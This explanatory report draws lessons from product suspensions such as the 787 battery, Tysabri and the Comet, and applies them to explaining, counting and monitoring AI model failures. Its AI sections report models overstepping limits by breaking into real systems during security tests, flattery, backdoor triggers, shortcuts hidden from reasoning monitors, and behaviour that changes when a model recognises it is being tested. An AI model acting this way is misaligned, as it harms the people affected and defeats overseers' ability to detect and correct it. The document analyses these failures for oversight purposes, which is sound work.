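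The changes to the cells could fail if the engineers had overlooked the real cause. The insulation and the enclosure did not depend on knowing the cause, and engineers could test both by overheating a cell. But such a test has to resemble conditions on the aircraft. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer drove a nail through a cell and saw no thermal runaway in the neighbouring cells, which helped convince Boeing that a short circuit could not spread. The test battery lacked the ground wire that connects the battery case to the aircraft. A later test with the wire in place did produce thermal runaway, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014).

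An incident at Narita airport in January 2014 tested the redesigned battery, when white smoke appeared under a parked Japan Airlines 787. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) describes one badly damaged cell and a neighbouring cell that had slight heat damage but still worked. The equipment outside the enclosure was unharmed, and the battery could still have supplied enough power to continue a flight. Investigators spent months dismantling cells and analysing their chemistry but again failed to find the cause.

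The Narita incident was strong evidence for the containment and mixed evidence for the changes to the cells. Before the grounding, the fleet had two battery failures in just under 52,000 flight hours. By the time of the incident, it had flown at most about 200,000 more. At the old rate, 200,000 hours would have produced seven or eight failures, so the cells had probably become more reliable, although a rate based on two failures is very uncertain. The Japanese authorities still wanted Boeing to keep looking for the cause and improve the cells further, which was sensible because the containment might not work every time.

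### Restricted use and monitoring

A regulator can manage a drug's side effects by limiting who takes it and watching those patients closely. The FDA did this with natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug it approved in November 2004. Within weeks, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported that two patients in a long-running trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. A third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, soon followed. In February 2005 the company withdrew the drug from sale and the FDA halted its trials.

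Doctors could partly explain the cases. Natalizumab keeps certain immune cells from moving out of the blood into inflamed tissue, and PML mostly affects people with weakened immune systems. But nobody could predict which patients would fall ill. Both multiple sclerosis patients had also been taking interferon beta, which affects the immune system too, so the combination might have caused the disease.

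Biogen Idec then re-examined the patients from its trials and found no more cases. This made the risk look limited, but three cases are too few to measure it, because the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to nearly nine. FDA staff called the risk "not well quantified" in documents for the agency's advisers, according to Psychiatric Times. The 12 advisers nevertheless voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring the drug back, because it was effective at preventing relapses. Five of them opposed offering it as a first treatment.

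The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006) sets out the terms on which the drug returned that June. The drug was meant for patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them. They were to take it without other drugs that alter the immune system. These patients had more to lose from a continued suspension, so under the threshold rule a higher probability of harm was acceptable for them. Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre had to register. Doctors were to scan each patient's brain before treatment, so they could later tell PML from worsening multiple sclerosis, and to examine the patient at three months, six months and every six months after that.

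*Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, by FDA officials Jones and Katz, describes how the programme enforced its rules. Staff completed a checklist before each infusion. If an answer suggested a problem, the patient could not have the infusion until the prescriber specifically authorised it. If a centre did not return the checklist, the company normally stopped sending the drug for that patient.

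Cases of PML then appeared in patients who took natalizumab alone, as FDA (2006) later told doctors, so avoiding combinations was not enough to remove the risk. Because the programme recorded both the infections and the number of people treated, it also showed that the risk rose with longer treatment, especially after two years, and was higher in patients who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. Doctors could use this information when deciding whether a patient should start or continue treatment.

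Jones and Katz ended their presentation by asking whether the programme helped. It clearly helped the FDA learn about the risk. It is harder to tell whether it prevented many deaths, because PML had no known treatment and there was no comparable group of patients outside the programme. A regulator that chooses this route accepts that some people will be harmed while it learns, so patients need to know this. The FDA required centres to give patients a written guide to the risks before every infusion.

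### Showing that the harm is rare enough

An authority can also reinstate a product after a long enough run of uses without harm. By the rule of three, if no harm occurs in n uses, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harm is about 3 ÷ n.

The same rule applied to the 3,000 heaters with new thermostats. It comes from finding the value of p, the chance of harm in each use, at which n uses in a row would all be safe only 5% of the time:

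(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n. A manufacturer therefore needs about 30,000 uses without an event to show that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 uses, or about 47,000 uses if one event occurs.

Even a product that meets the standard can easily fail this test, as the table shows.

| True rate of harm | Chance of no event in 30,000 uses |
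|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |

If an authority requires a run with no events, a product twice as safe as the standard would still fail about four times out of five. The authority should decide beforehand what it will do if a single event occurs. Otherwise it may reject a good product or excuse a bad one.

The test is impractical for very rare harms. Boeing originally estimated that a 787 battery cell would overheat and vent about once in 10 million flight hours. To demonstrate that rate for the new battery, airlines would have had to fly 30 million hours without a failure, which would take 50 aircraft more than 160 years at ten hours a day. Similarly, the FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests of the 737 MAX, but 4,000 hours without a crash would by themselves show only that the MAX crashes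 less than once in about 1,300 hours. The tests were much more informative than that because engineers knew the mechanism and could check how the aircraft behaved when a sensor failed.

The uses counted as evidence also have to resemble those the authority cares about. Boeing's estimate for the 787 relied on about 14,000 industrial battery cells that had never failed. Those cells were similar in design to the 787's, but the NTSB found that the manufacturer had not compared how the cells were used in industry and on aircraft. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two failures in the first 52,000 flight hours would have been less than one in 10,000. If conditions on the aircraft accounted for the higher failure rate, including more industrial cells would not have corrected the estimate.

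The rule of three also assumes that the risk stays the same from one use to the next. When the FDA approved natalizumab, about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken it for at least a year and none was known to have PML. By the rule, the risk over a year of treatment was probably below about one in 370. That figure revealed little about the risk in the third year, and the first two patients with PML had both been taking the drug for more than two years.

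If the harm also occurs without the product, an authority cannot expect to see no cases among users. It has to compare the rate among users with the background rate, as researchers did in the large trials of the vaccines that followed RotaShield. Suspension also stops new data from routine use, so the evidence has to come from trials, from records made before the suspension or from places that still use the product. Japan could restart two infant vaccines after a month in 2011 partly because it could compare its figures with those of other countries. Without such records, an authority may have to let a small number of people use the product again under close monitoring.

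### The Comet's return

The de Havilland Comet shows what can happen when an authority relies on guesses about the cause. In 1952 this British aircraft became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in flight near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline BOAC voluntarily withdrew its Comets and began taking them apart to look for a fault, according to the newsreel script *Comets grounded for Examination* (Learning on Screen, 1954).

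Engineers did not find the cause, so they modified whatever they thought might have been responsible. They changed the airframe, the controls, and the engines' fire detection and protection, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYY, Thursday 8 April 1954*. They did not consider fatigue of the fuselage, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated stress. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* quotes the British transport minister as acknowledging that the cause might be something else, possibly shared with an earlier crash near Calcutta. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, while crews were still recovering wreckage from the sea.

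On 8 April a second Comet was lost, near Naples, with 21 people aboard. It had the modifications, and in February its cabin had passed a pressure test at 11 pounds per square inch, about a third more than in normal flight. But a single test shows only that the cabin was strong enough on the day of the test. Pressurising the cabin stretches the metal on every flight, so a crack can grow until the cabin breaks open on an ordinary flight.

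Investigators at Farnborough, a government research centre, then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water. They repeatedly raised the water pressure inside it to imitate the strain of a flight, while jacks flexed the wings. Eventually the cabin broke near the windows from metal fatigue, according to another newsreel script held by Learning on Screen. The minister told Parliament that the official inquiry had found that fatigue caused the crash near Elba (Hansard, 1955). The inquiry could not be certain about the crash near Naples because nobody had been able to salvage the wreckage.

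The Comet and the 787 both returned to service before the cause of their failures was known, but Boeing had prepared for the possibility that all its guesses were wrong by fitting an enclosure that could protect the aircraft even if an unforeseen fault made a battery burn. Nothing on the Comet could protect the passengers if the cabin burst at high altitude. When a failure is immediately disastrous, containment may be impossible, and the authority has to wait until it knows the cause or has very good evidence that the failure will not happen again. In 1954 it could have waited for ground tests that simulated years of flying.

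### Setting exit conditions at the start

Elwell shows that an unexplained suspension can be hard to end, but this is seldom a good reason not to begin one. If the probability of harm remains above the threshold, suspending the product is as justified in the twentieth month as in the first. The exception is when a longer suspension does more lasting damage, because people lose confidence in the product or its manufacturer abandons it. For a vaccine during an epidemic, that damage could be large enough to change the decision.

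The greater danger is that the evidence changes and the suspension continues anyway, as happened with Japan's suspended recommendation of the HPV vaccine. An authority can reduce this danger by deciding at the start what would end the suspension and when it will next review the evidence. CDC did part of this when it postponed RotaShield vaccination only until November.

The conditions for return should describe a result. "Complete the modifications" would have been a useless condition for the Comet, because engineers could have met it without making the cabin any safer. The FAA's requirement that a MAX survive a stabiliser failure even if its crew reacts slowly was much better, because Boeing could choose how to meet it and the FAA could test whether it had.

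An authority could write such conditions before it knows the cause. In March 2019 the FAA could have announced that the MAX would return if the flight recorders showed an unrelated cause for the second crash, or if Boeing showed that no single sensor failure could bring the aircraft down. It would later have had to add a condition for the computer fault found during the review. An authority needs the freedom to add conditions, but it should have to name the new danger each time, so that a manufacturer can tell a newly discovered problem from a reluctance to decide.

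## How far the failures of AI models can be explained

Boeing could remove the fault in MCAS because people had written the software's rules and engineers could read them, but nobody writes the rules that a large language model follows. Given time, developers usually find faults in the ordinary software around a model. They often have a plausible idea of what went wrong in training, but they can seldom trace a failure through the model's calculations.

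### Why a large model is opaque

A language model predicts how a text will continue, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The program that runs the model is fairly short, and most of the model's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that set how strongly each step of the calculation affects the next. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and some newer models have trillions.

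The basic unit of the calculation is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and, in the simplest version, passes on the total if it is above zero. A made-up neuron that detects angry messages might calculate:

output = max(0, 2 × exclamation marks − 3 × thank-yous − 1)

Anyone can read this rule. A message with three exclamation marks and no thanks scores 5, and adding two thank-yous brings the score down to zero. But in a large model, a neuron may have thousands of inputs, almost all of them unlabelled results of earlier calculations, and its output feeds into thousands of later ones.

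A training program, not an engineer, sets a model's weights. They start random. The program shows the model some text, measures how wrong its prediction was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, the program rewards answers that people or other software rate highly. Engineers decide what to reward, but many sets of weights could earn the same reward. If the raters enjoy flattery, a model that flatters people may score as well as one that helps them.

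The developer of an AI model has every weight and can record every intermediate number while the model produces an answer, whereas NASA had no record of what a Toyota's software was doing just before the car sped up. But it is hard to know what the numbers mean, so an engineer who wants to find out whether a model will help with a threatening letter if the user claims to be a novelist generally has to try the request.

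### Faults in the software around the model

The software around an AI model sends each request to a server, adds the developer's standing instructions and picks each token from the probabilities the model calculates. People wrote this software, so they can debug it like any other program.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers were getting worse, although the models' weights had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem looked at first like normal variation but came from three separate bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third caused the system to select lower-quality responses too often.

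Anthropic's postmortem gave several reasons why its tests had missed the bugs. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so the test scores hardly changed. The bugs affected different types of hardware at different rates, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The first of these bugs was too rare to detect with an ordinary test. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. If half of the affected answers changed from right to wrong, the model's score on a test would fall by 0.4 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions that the model normally gets 80% right, chance typically moves the score by more than a point, and a tester would need about 40,000 questions to see the drop clearly. In its worst hour, at the end of August, the bug affected 16% of requests. Under the same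 assumption, the score would drop by eight points, which a tester could easily detect with 1,000 questions, but only by happening to use the affected servers at the right time.

Once engineers had found the bugs, they could explain them about as well as the technician could explain the welded thermostat. They could work out which requests would go wrong, reproduce the errors and remove the cause. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, records that by 12 September the company had identified the causes and put a remedy in place for each. The company closed the incident five days later after seeing no further problems.

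Elon Musk's company xAI also blamed the software surrounding its model in July 2025, when its Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. The company switched off Grok's replies that day. Four days later it explained that a software update had added outdated instructions to the text Grok received with each post. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI said its engineers had found the harmful lines by removing instructions and checking how the replies changed. Each attempt at this kind of removal test takes minutes with a chatbot.

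xAI described the cause as independent of the underlying model, which is only half true. The instructions were outside the model, but they produced those messages because of how the model responded to them. A different model might merely have been rude. By contrast, a bug that picks the wrong tokens would damage the answers of any model. Deleting Grok's instructions ended the incident without showing whether other wording, perhaps from a user, could produce the same messages.

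Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The error explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not everything it did there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to both poor operational security and the model's "motivated reasoning" and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

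The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar problem without any configuration error. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). So correcting the partner's configuration would not have been enough. Anthropic's other explanation, "willingness to take harmful actions", mostly restates what happened. Without knowing which tasks trigger that willingness, an engineer cannot predict the next incident or say what would prevent it.

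### Causes in training

A training-level cause is a feature of a model's training, such as a reward or a dataset, that someone has shown to produce a behaviour. The best evidence comes from comparing two copies of a model whose training differed only in that feature. Developers often have to explain a failure before they have made this comparison.

OpenAI was in this position in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took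 about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and decided to trust the users. Their approval was poor evidence, because people tend to approve of flattery. A larger trial measuring the same approval would only have made OpenAI more confident.

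OpenAI suspected that the rewards were the cause. In this stage of training, the model writes several answers, the company scores them on several measures, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

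A small change in the balance could do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main measure and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | Candid |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | Flattering |

The preference reverses when user approval counts for more than a third of the total. This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding flattery, and a change that looks harmless alone can have a large effect when other changes have already shifted the weighting.

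OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old version was a removal test for the whole update, so it showed that something in the update was responsible but not which part. OpenAI said the changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Separating the effects of just those three would require training up to eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and ten changes would require up to 1,024. Testing each change separately would require fewer versions, but OpenAI had already found that the changes looked beneficial that way. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up data, so its explanation was plausible but unproven.

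In October 2026, Google described a training-level cause for which it had better evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misconduct. One kind of misconduct is the shortcut, or reward hack, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

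According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

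If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the later 126, so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A safety team that monitored only the wording of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model was getting worse.

Google also had a similar run for comparison, in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This evidence is much stronger than OpenAI's evidence about GPT-4o because it includes a comparison without the suspected cause. But the affected run was small and was not part of training any product, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. Google's conclusion that it should not penalise what a model writes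 in its reasoning does not depend on the exact size.

### A small dataset with broad effects

Even a developer that knows exactly what it changed may fail to predict the result. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were harmful or hostile to humans, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on one bad behaviour had produced many others.

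The researchers tested the cause well. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security lesson. The insecure code was therefore not sufficient by itself, and the context in which the model learned to write it also mattered. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The resulting model misbehaved mostly when the phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have declared it safe.

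With this explanation, other researchers can reproduce the failure by repeating the training, or remove it by leaving out the harmful examples. The explanation is poor at prediction, because the researchers had not expected the result, and a developer who knows about it still cannot tell which other narrow datasets will have broad effects. It also does not show what changed inside the model.

### Mechanisms inside the model

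OpenAI researchers investigated that internal change and published their results in June 2025. At each step of its work, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list are often hard to interpret, so the researchers used a tool called a sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a small number of features taken from a very large set:

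activations ≈ (strength₁ × feature₁) + (strength₂ × feature₂) + …

Each feature is a fixed list of numbers, and for any given text nearly all features have a strength of zero. Researchers can look at the texts in which a feature is strong and guess what it represents.

The team compared the features before and after the harmful training and shortlisted those that had become stronger. One of them was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding this feature to a normal model's activations made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced the misalignment. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code brought one misaligned model's rate of bad answers back to zero.

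The interventions matter more than the label because changing the feature altered the behaviour. If the feature had merely been common in bad answers, it might have been a by-product. This is still only one step in the mechanism. It suggests that the model had learned about unpleasant characters from its original training text and that the insecure code made it answer more like one. It does not show exactly how the code examples strengthened the feature, or why one question got a hostile answer and the next a normal one. The researchers also knew beforehand which behaviour to look for and which data had caused it, whereas a team investigating an accident may know neither.

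Auditors are beginning to work with less information. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults, including emergent misalignment. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original to look for those behind the trained behaviour, and built methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They report that the extra training reused functions the neurons already had, which fits OpenAI's account of an existing persona. This comparison requires the original model, which a developer normally has but an outside authority may not.

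The same study examined "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of them appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model treated this way can fail a test of that knowledge and look repaired, even though the right prompt or a little more training might bring the knowledge back.

Internal tools can also reveal failures that ordinary tests miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well in Anthropic's tests for misconduct, partly because it was good at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with that recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind researchers. This figure is better evidence than the original score, but it is still uncertain.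 The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate could be higher, and it may have changed other things about the model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into ordinary language. It consists of two models trained together. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction will usually be less accurate.

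When Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this anywhere. A description can produce a good reconstruction and still be false. Because nothing in the training directly rewards accuracy, the two models could settle on wording that works well between them but misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. An authority that wanted to use such a description as evidence should probably expect it to be checked in the same way.

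### How far researchers have got

At the end of 2026, researchers can find some internal causes of some behaviours, but they cannot fully explain how a large model works. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

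Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. These two leading teams have a professional interest in complete explanations and would presumably have pursued them if they had seemed close, though they could both be wrong about what is achievable.

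Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is less cautious. He believes that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights, and thinks they gave up on individual neurons too early. Many had concluded that large models pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, partly because a famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames much of the confusion on that model's design and on weak tools. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

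If this is right, investigations would be much easier. But the essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and an investigator who understood each neuron would still have to find out which of them combined to produce a particular failure and whether they would do so again in a different conversation.

A model's written reasoning has often been the easiest place to look for the cause of an action, but it is becoming less useful, which gives some urgency to finding other ways to explain failures. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's accidental penalty shows that training can also teach a model to leave out the part of its reasoning that an investigator wants to read.

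### Copying and retraining

Developers have an important advantage over doctors because they can send the same request to two copies of a model that differ in a single instruction or reward, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. Nobody could give RotaShield to an infant and also see what would have happened to the same infant without it.

Sending the same requests to the old and new versions of a model removes much of the difficulty with background rates and confounding. Suppose OpenAI had sent 10,000 saved requests to both the old and the new GPT-4o and found flattery in 300 of the old model's answers and 900 of the new model's. The old model's 3% would be the background rate, and a change in who uses ChatGPT could not explain the increase because both models received identical requests. Someone would still have to define flattery and judge the answers fairly.

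Replaying saved requests to compare an old model with a new one works best for single answers. In a long conversation, the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier replies, so an engineer cannot simply replay what people wrote to the old model. Requests to an agent, a model that acts on other computer systems, are even harder to repeat because those systems may have changed. The saved requests may also not include the rare ones that cause the worst failures.

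Retraining a model takes much more time and computing power than rerunning it. A developer can give a finished model a small amount of extra training in hours or days, as Betley and colleagues did, but repeating the main training of a leading model can take months and a large share of the company's computers. Researchers therefore test most possible causes in training on small models and hope that the results carry over to larger ones. Researchers also need the model's weights and training records, so an authority usually has to rely on the developer to run the experiment or let outsiders run it.

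### Which explanations come in time

These cases give a rough idea of how long developers and researchers need.

| Failure | Explanation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Added instructions | 4 days after the posts |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Changed rewards (tentative) | 7 days after the release was complete |
| Claude's poor answers in 2025 | Three bugs | About five weeks after the first bug |
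| Claude's break-ins during security tests | A configuration error and two tendencies | 32 days after disclosure for a provisional account, 41 for a full assessment |
| Mythos 5's actions in the UK test | Assessment of the model's behaviour | 80 days after AISI's report |
| Emergent misalignment | An internal feature | About four months after Betley and colleagues' first results |

The times are not strictly comparable, because some are counted from the failure and others from its disclosure, and a company under government orders might work faster. Part of the delay also comes from finding the incidents rather than interpreting them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of its security tests, missed one of the four incidents, and later widened the search to about 481 million records. Even so, the government's controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, and only the explanations for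 Grok and GPT-4o would have been ready in that time.

xAI and OpenAI both acted without waiting for an explanation. xAI could see the posts, and OpenAI could see how the new model was treating people. OpenAI could also return to an earlier version, much as airlines in 2025 could return the A320's computer to older software without settling whether radiation had caused the dive. An explanation of a model's internal mechanism will probably come too late for the first decision on a suspension, but a monitor built and tested beforehand could provide evidence on the first day.

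A developer can often roughly locate the cause of a failure long before it can explain it. It can test whether the failure recurs without the standing instructions, on different servers and on the previous version of the model, which may take only hours if the failure is easy to reproduce. If the failure disappears without the instructions, the developer can correct them and keep the model in use while checking whether other wording brings the failure back. If only the new version fails, the authority can suspend that version and let people use the old one. If every version fails in the same way, there is no safe version to return to, and the authority has to decide whether to suspend the model even though a quick explanation is unlikely.

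## Counting and reproducing the failures of AI models

An authority that cannot explain an AI model's failure can still ask how often it occurs and whether anyone can reproduce it. Bad answers are fairly easy to sample and rerun. Harm to the people who read them is much harder to measure, because some users would have fallen ill whatever the model told them. A chatbot can also give thousands of people bad advice that they ignore, or do harm over weeks of conversation in which each answer looks acceptable.

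### Rare failures in large numbers

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every million responses, and its developer checks 100,000 responses before release. The chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 10%

If a model gives a dangerous response about once in a million times, its developer will probably see nothing wrong in testing. But if the model then gives 100 million responses a day, about 100 of them will be dangerous. By the rule of three, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

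A developer can easily generate three million answers, but usually needs another model to judge them. If that model wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms alongside the three real failures.

Testers need far fewer tests if they know which kinds of requests cause failures. Suppose all the dangerous answers come from the one request in 1,000 that concerns self-harm. Among those requests the failure rate is one in 1,000, so 3,000 tests drawn from them have a 95% chance of finding a failure. But it can be hard to know what to test. Few testers would have tried the trigger phrase that Betley and colleagues hid in one of their models.

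OpenAI used targeted tests when it updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes sets of more than 1,000 conversations, which the company selected because its models were likely to handle them badly. The failure rates on such tests are far higher than in ordinary use, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that they do not represent average traffic. Even the improvement from one version to the next can differ between the tests and real use:

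| Topic | Test failures, old and new GPT-5 | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% and 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests showed the right direction every time, but on two of the three topics they overstated how well the update worked in use. An authority that wants to know how many people receive bad answers needs a random sample of real conversations as well as a set of hard ones.

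### Comparing two versions

A frequent question after an update is whether the new version fails more often than the old one. The number of answers a tester needs from each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. By this formula, detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% requires about 42,600 answers from each version.

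| Failure rate of old and new version | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1.0% and 1.2% | 42,600 |
| 1.00% and 1.01% | 15.6 million |
| One and two in a million | 23.5 million |

A rise of 0.2 percentage points sounds trivial, but at 100 million responses a day it means 200,000 more bad answers every day.

The formula assumes that every answer is an independent draw, which is often untrue. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. A failure rate of 1% might mean that every request fails 1% of the time, or that 1% of requests always fail. In the second case, a tester who collects 43 answers to each of 1,000 requests has 43,000 answers but has learned no more than one answer to each request would have shown.

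The difference also affects how easily an engineer can reproduce a failure. An engineer who reruns a request that always fails will see the problem on the first try. If the request fails one time in 100, the engineer needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A single good answer is therefore no reason to dismiss a user's complaint.

The judging has to stay constant too. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether answers to distressed users were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. With that much disagreement, slightly stricter judges could easily raise the measured failure rate from 1.0% to 1.2% even if the model's answers were no worse.

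### Drift and silent updates

A model's failure rate can change after release even if nobody changes the model. Statisticians call this drift, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several forms of it. The inputs may change, as when a hospital begins to treat older patients. An illness may become more common, as influenza does in winter. The correct answer to the same input may also change, as when doctors adopt a new guideline. A chatbot that gives legal advice would face this last problem whenever the law changed.

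A change in how people use a chatbot can look like a fault in a new version. Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.6% of ordinary conversations and in 4.6% of emotional ones. If 10% of conversations are emotional, the overall failure rate is 1.0%. If people start to confide in the chatbot more and that share rises to 15%, the overall rate rises to 1.2%, even though the chatbot handles each kind of conversation as well as before. An authority that looked only at the overall rate might suspend the latest version, then find that the previous one fails just as often under the same use. It can avoid this mistake by comparing the two versions' failure rates for each kind of conversation.

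The opposite problem is a product that changes while its name stays the same. In OpenAI's October 2025 figures, the August version of GPT-5 scored 27% on the test about psychosis and mania, and the October version scored 92%. A count of "GPT-5" failures over that autumn would have mixed two very different products. GM's investigators had the same trouble with the Cobalt's altered ignition switch. A developer can also change an AI model's standing instructions or safety filters in an afternoon, so a useful record of a failure needs the date and the exact configuration as well as the model's name.

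Dolin and colleagues want developers to treat monitoring as a formal statistical test. The developer first checks whether the inputs or the correct answers have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance that it fixed beforehand:

performance before − performance now > tolerance

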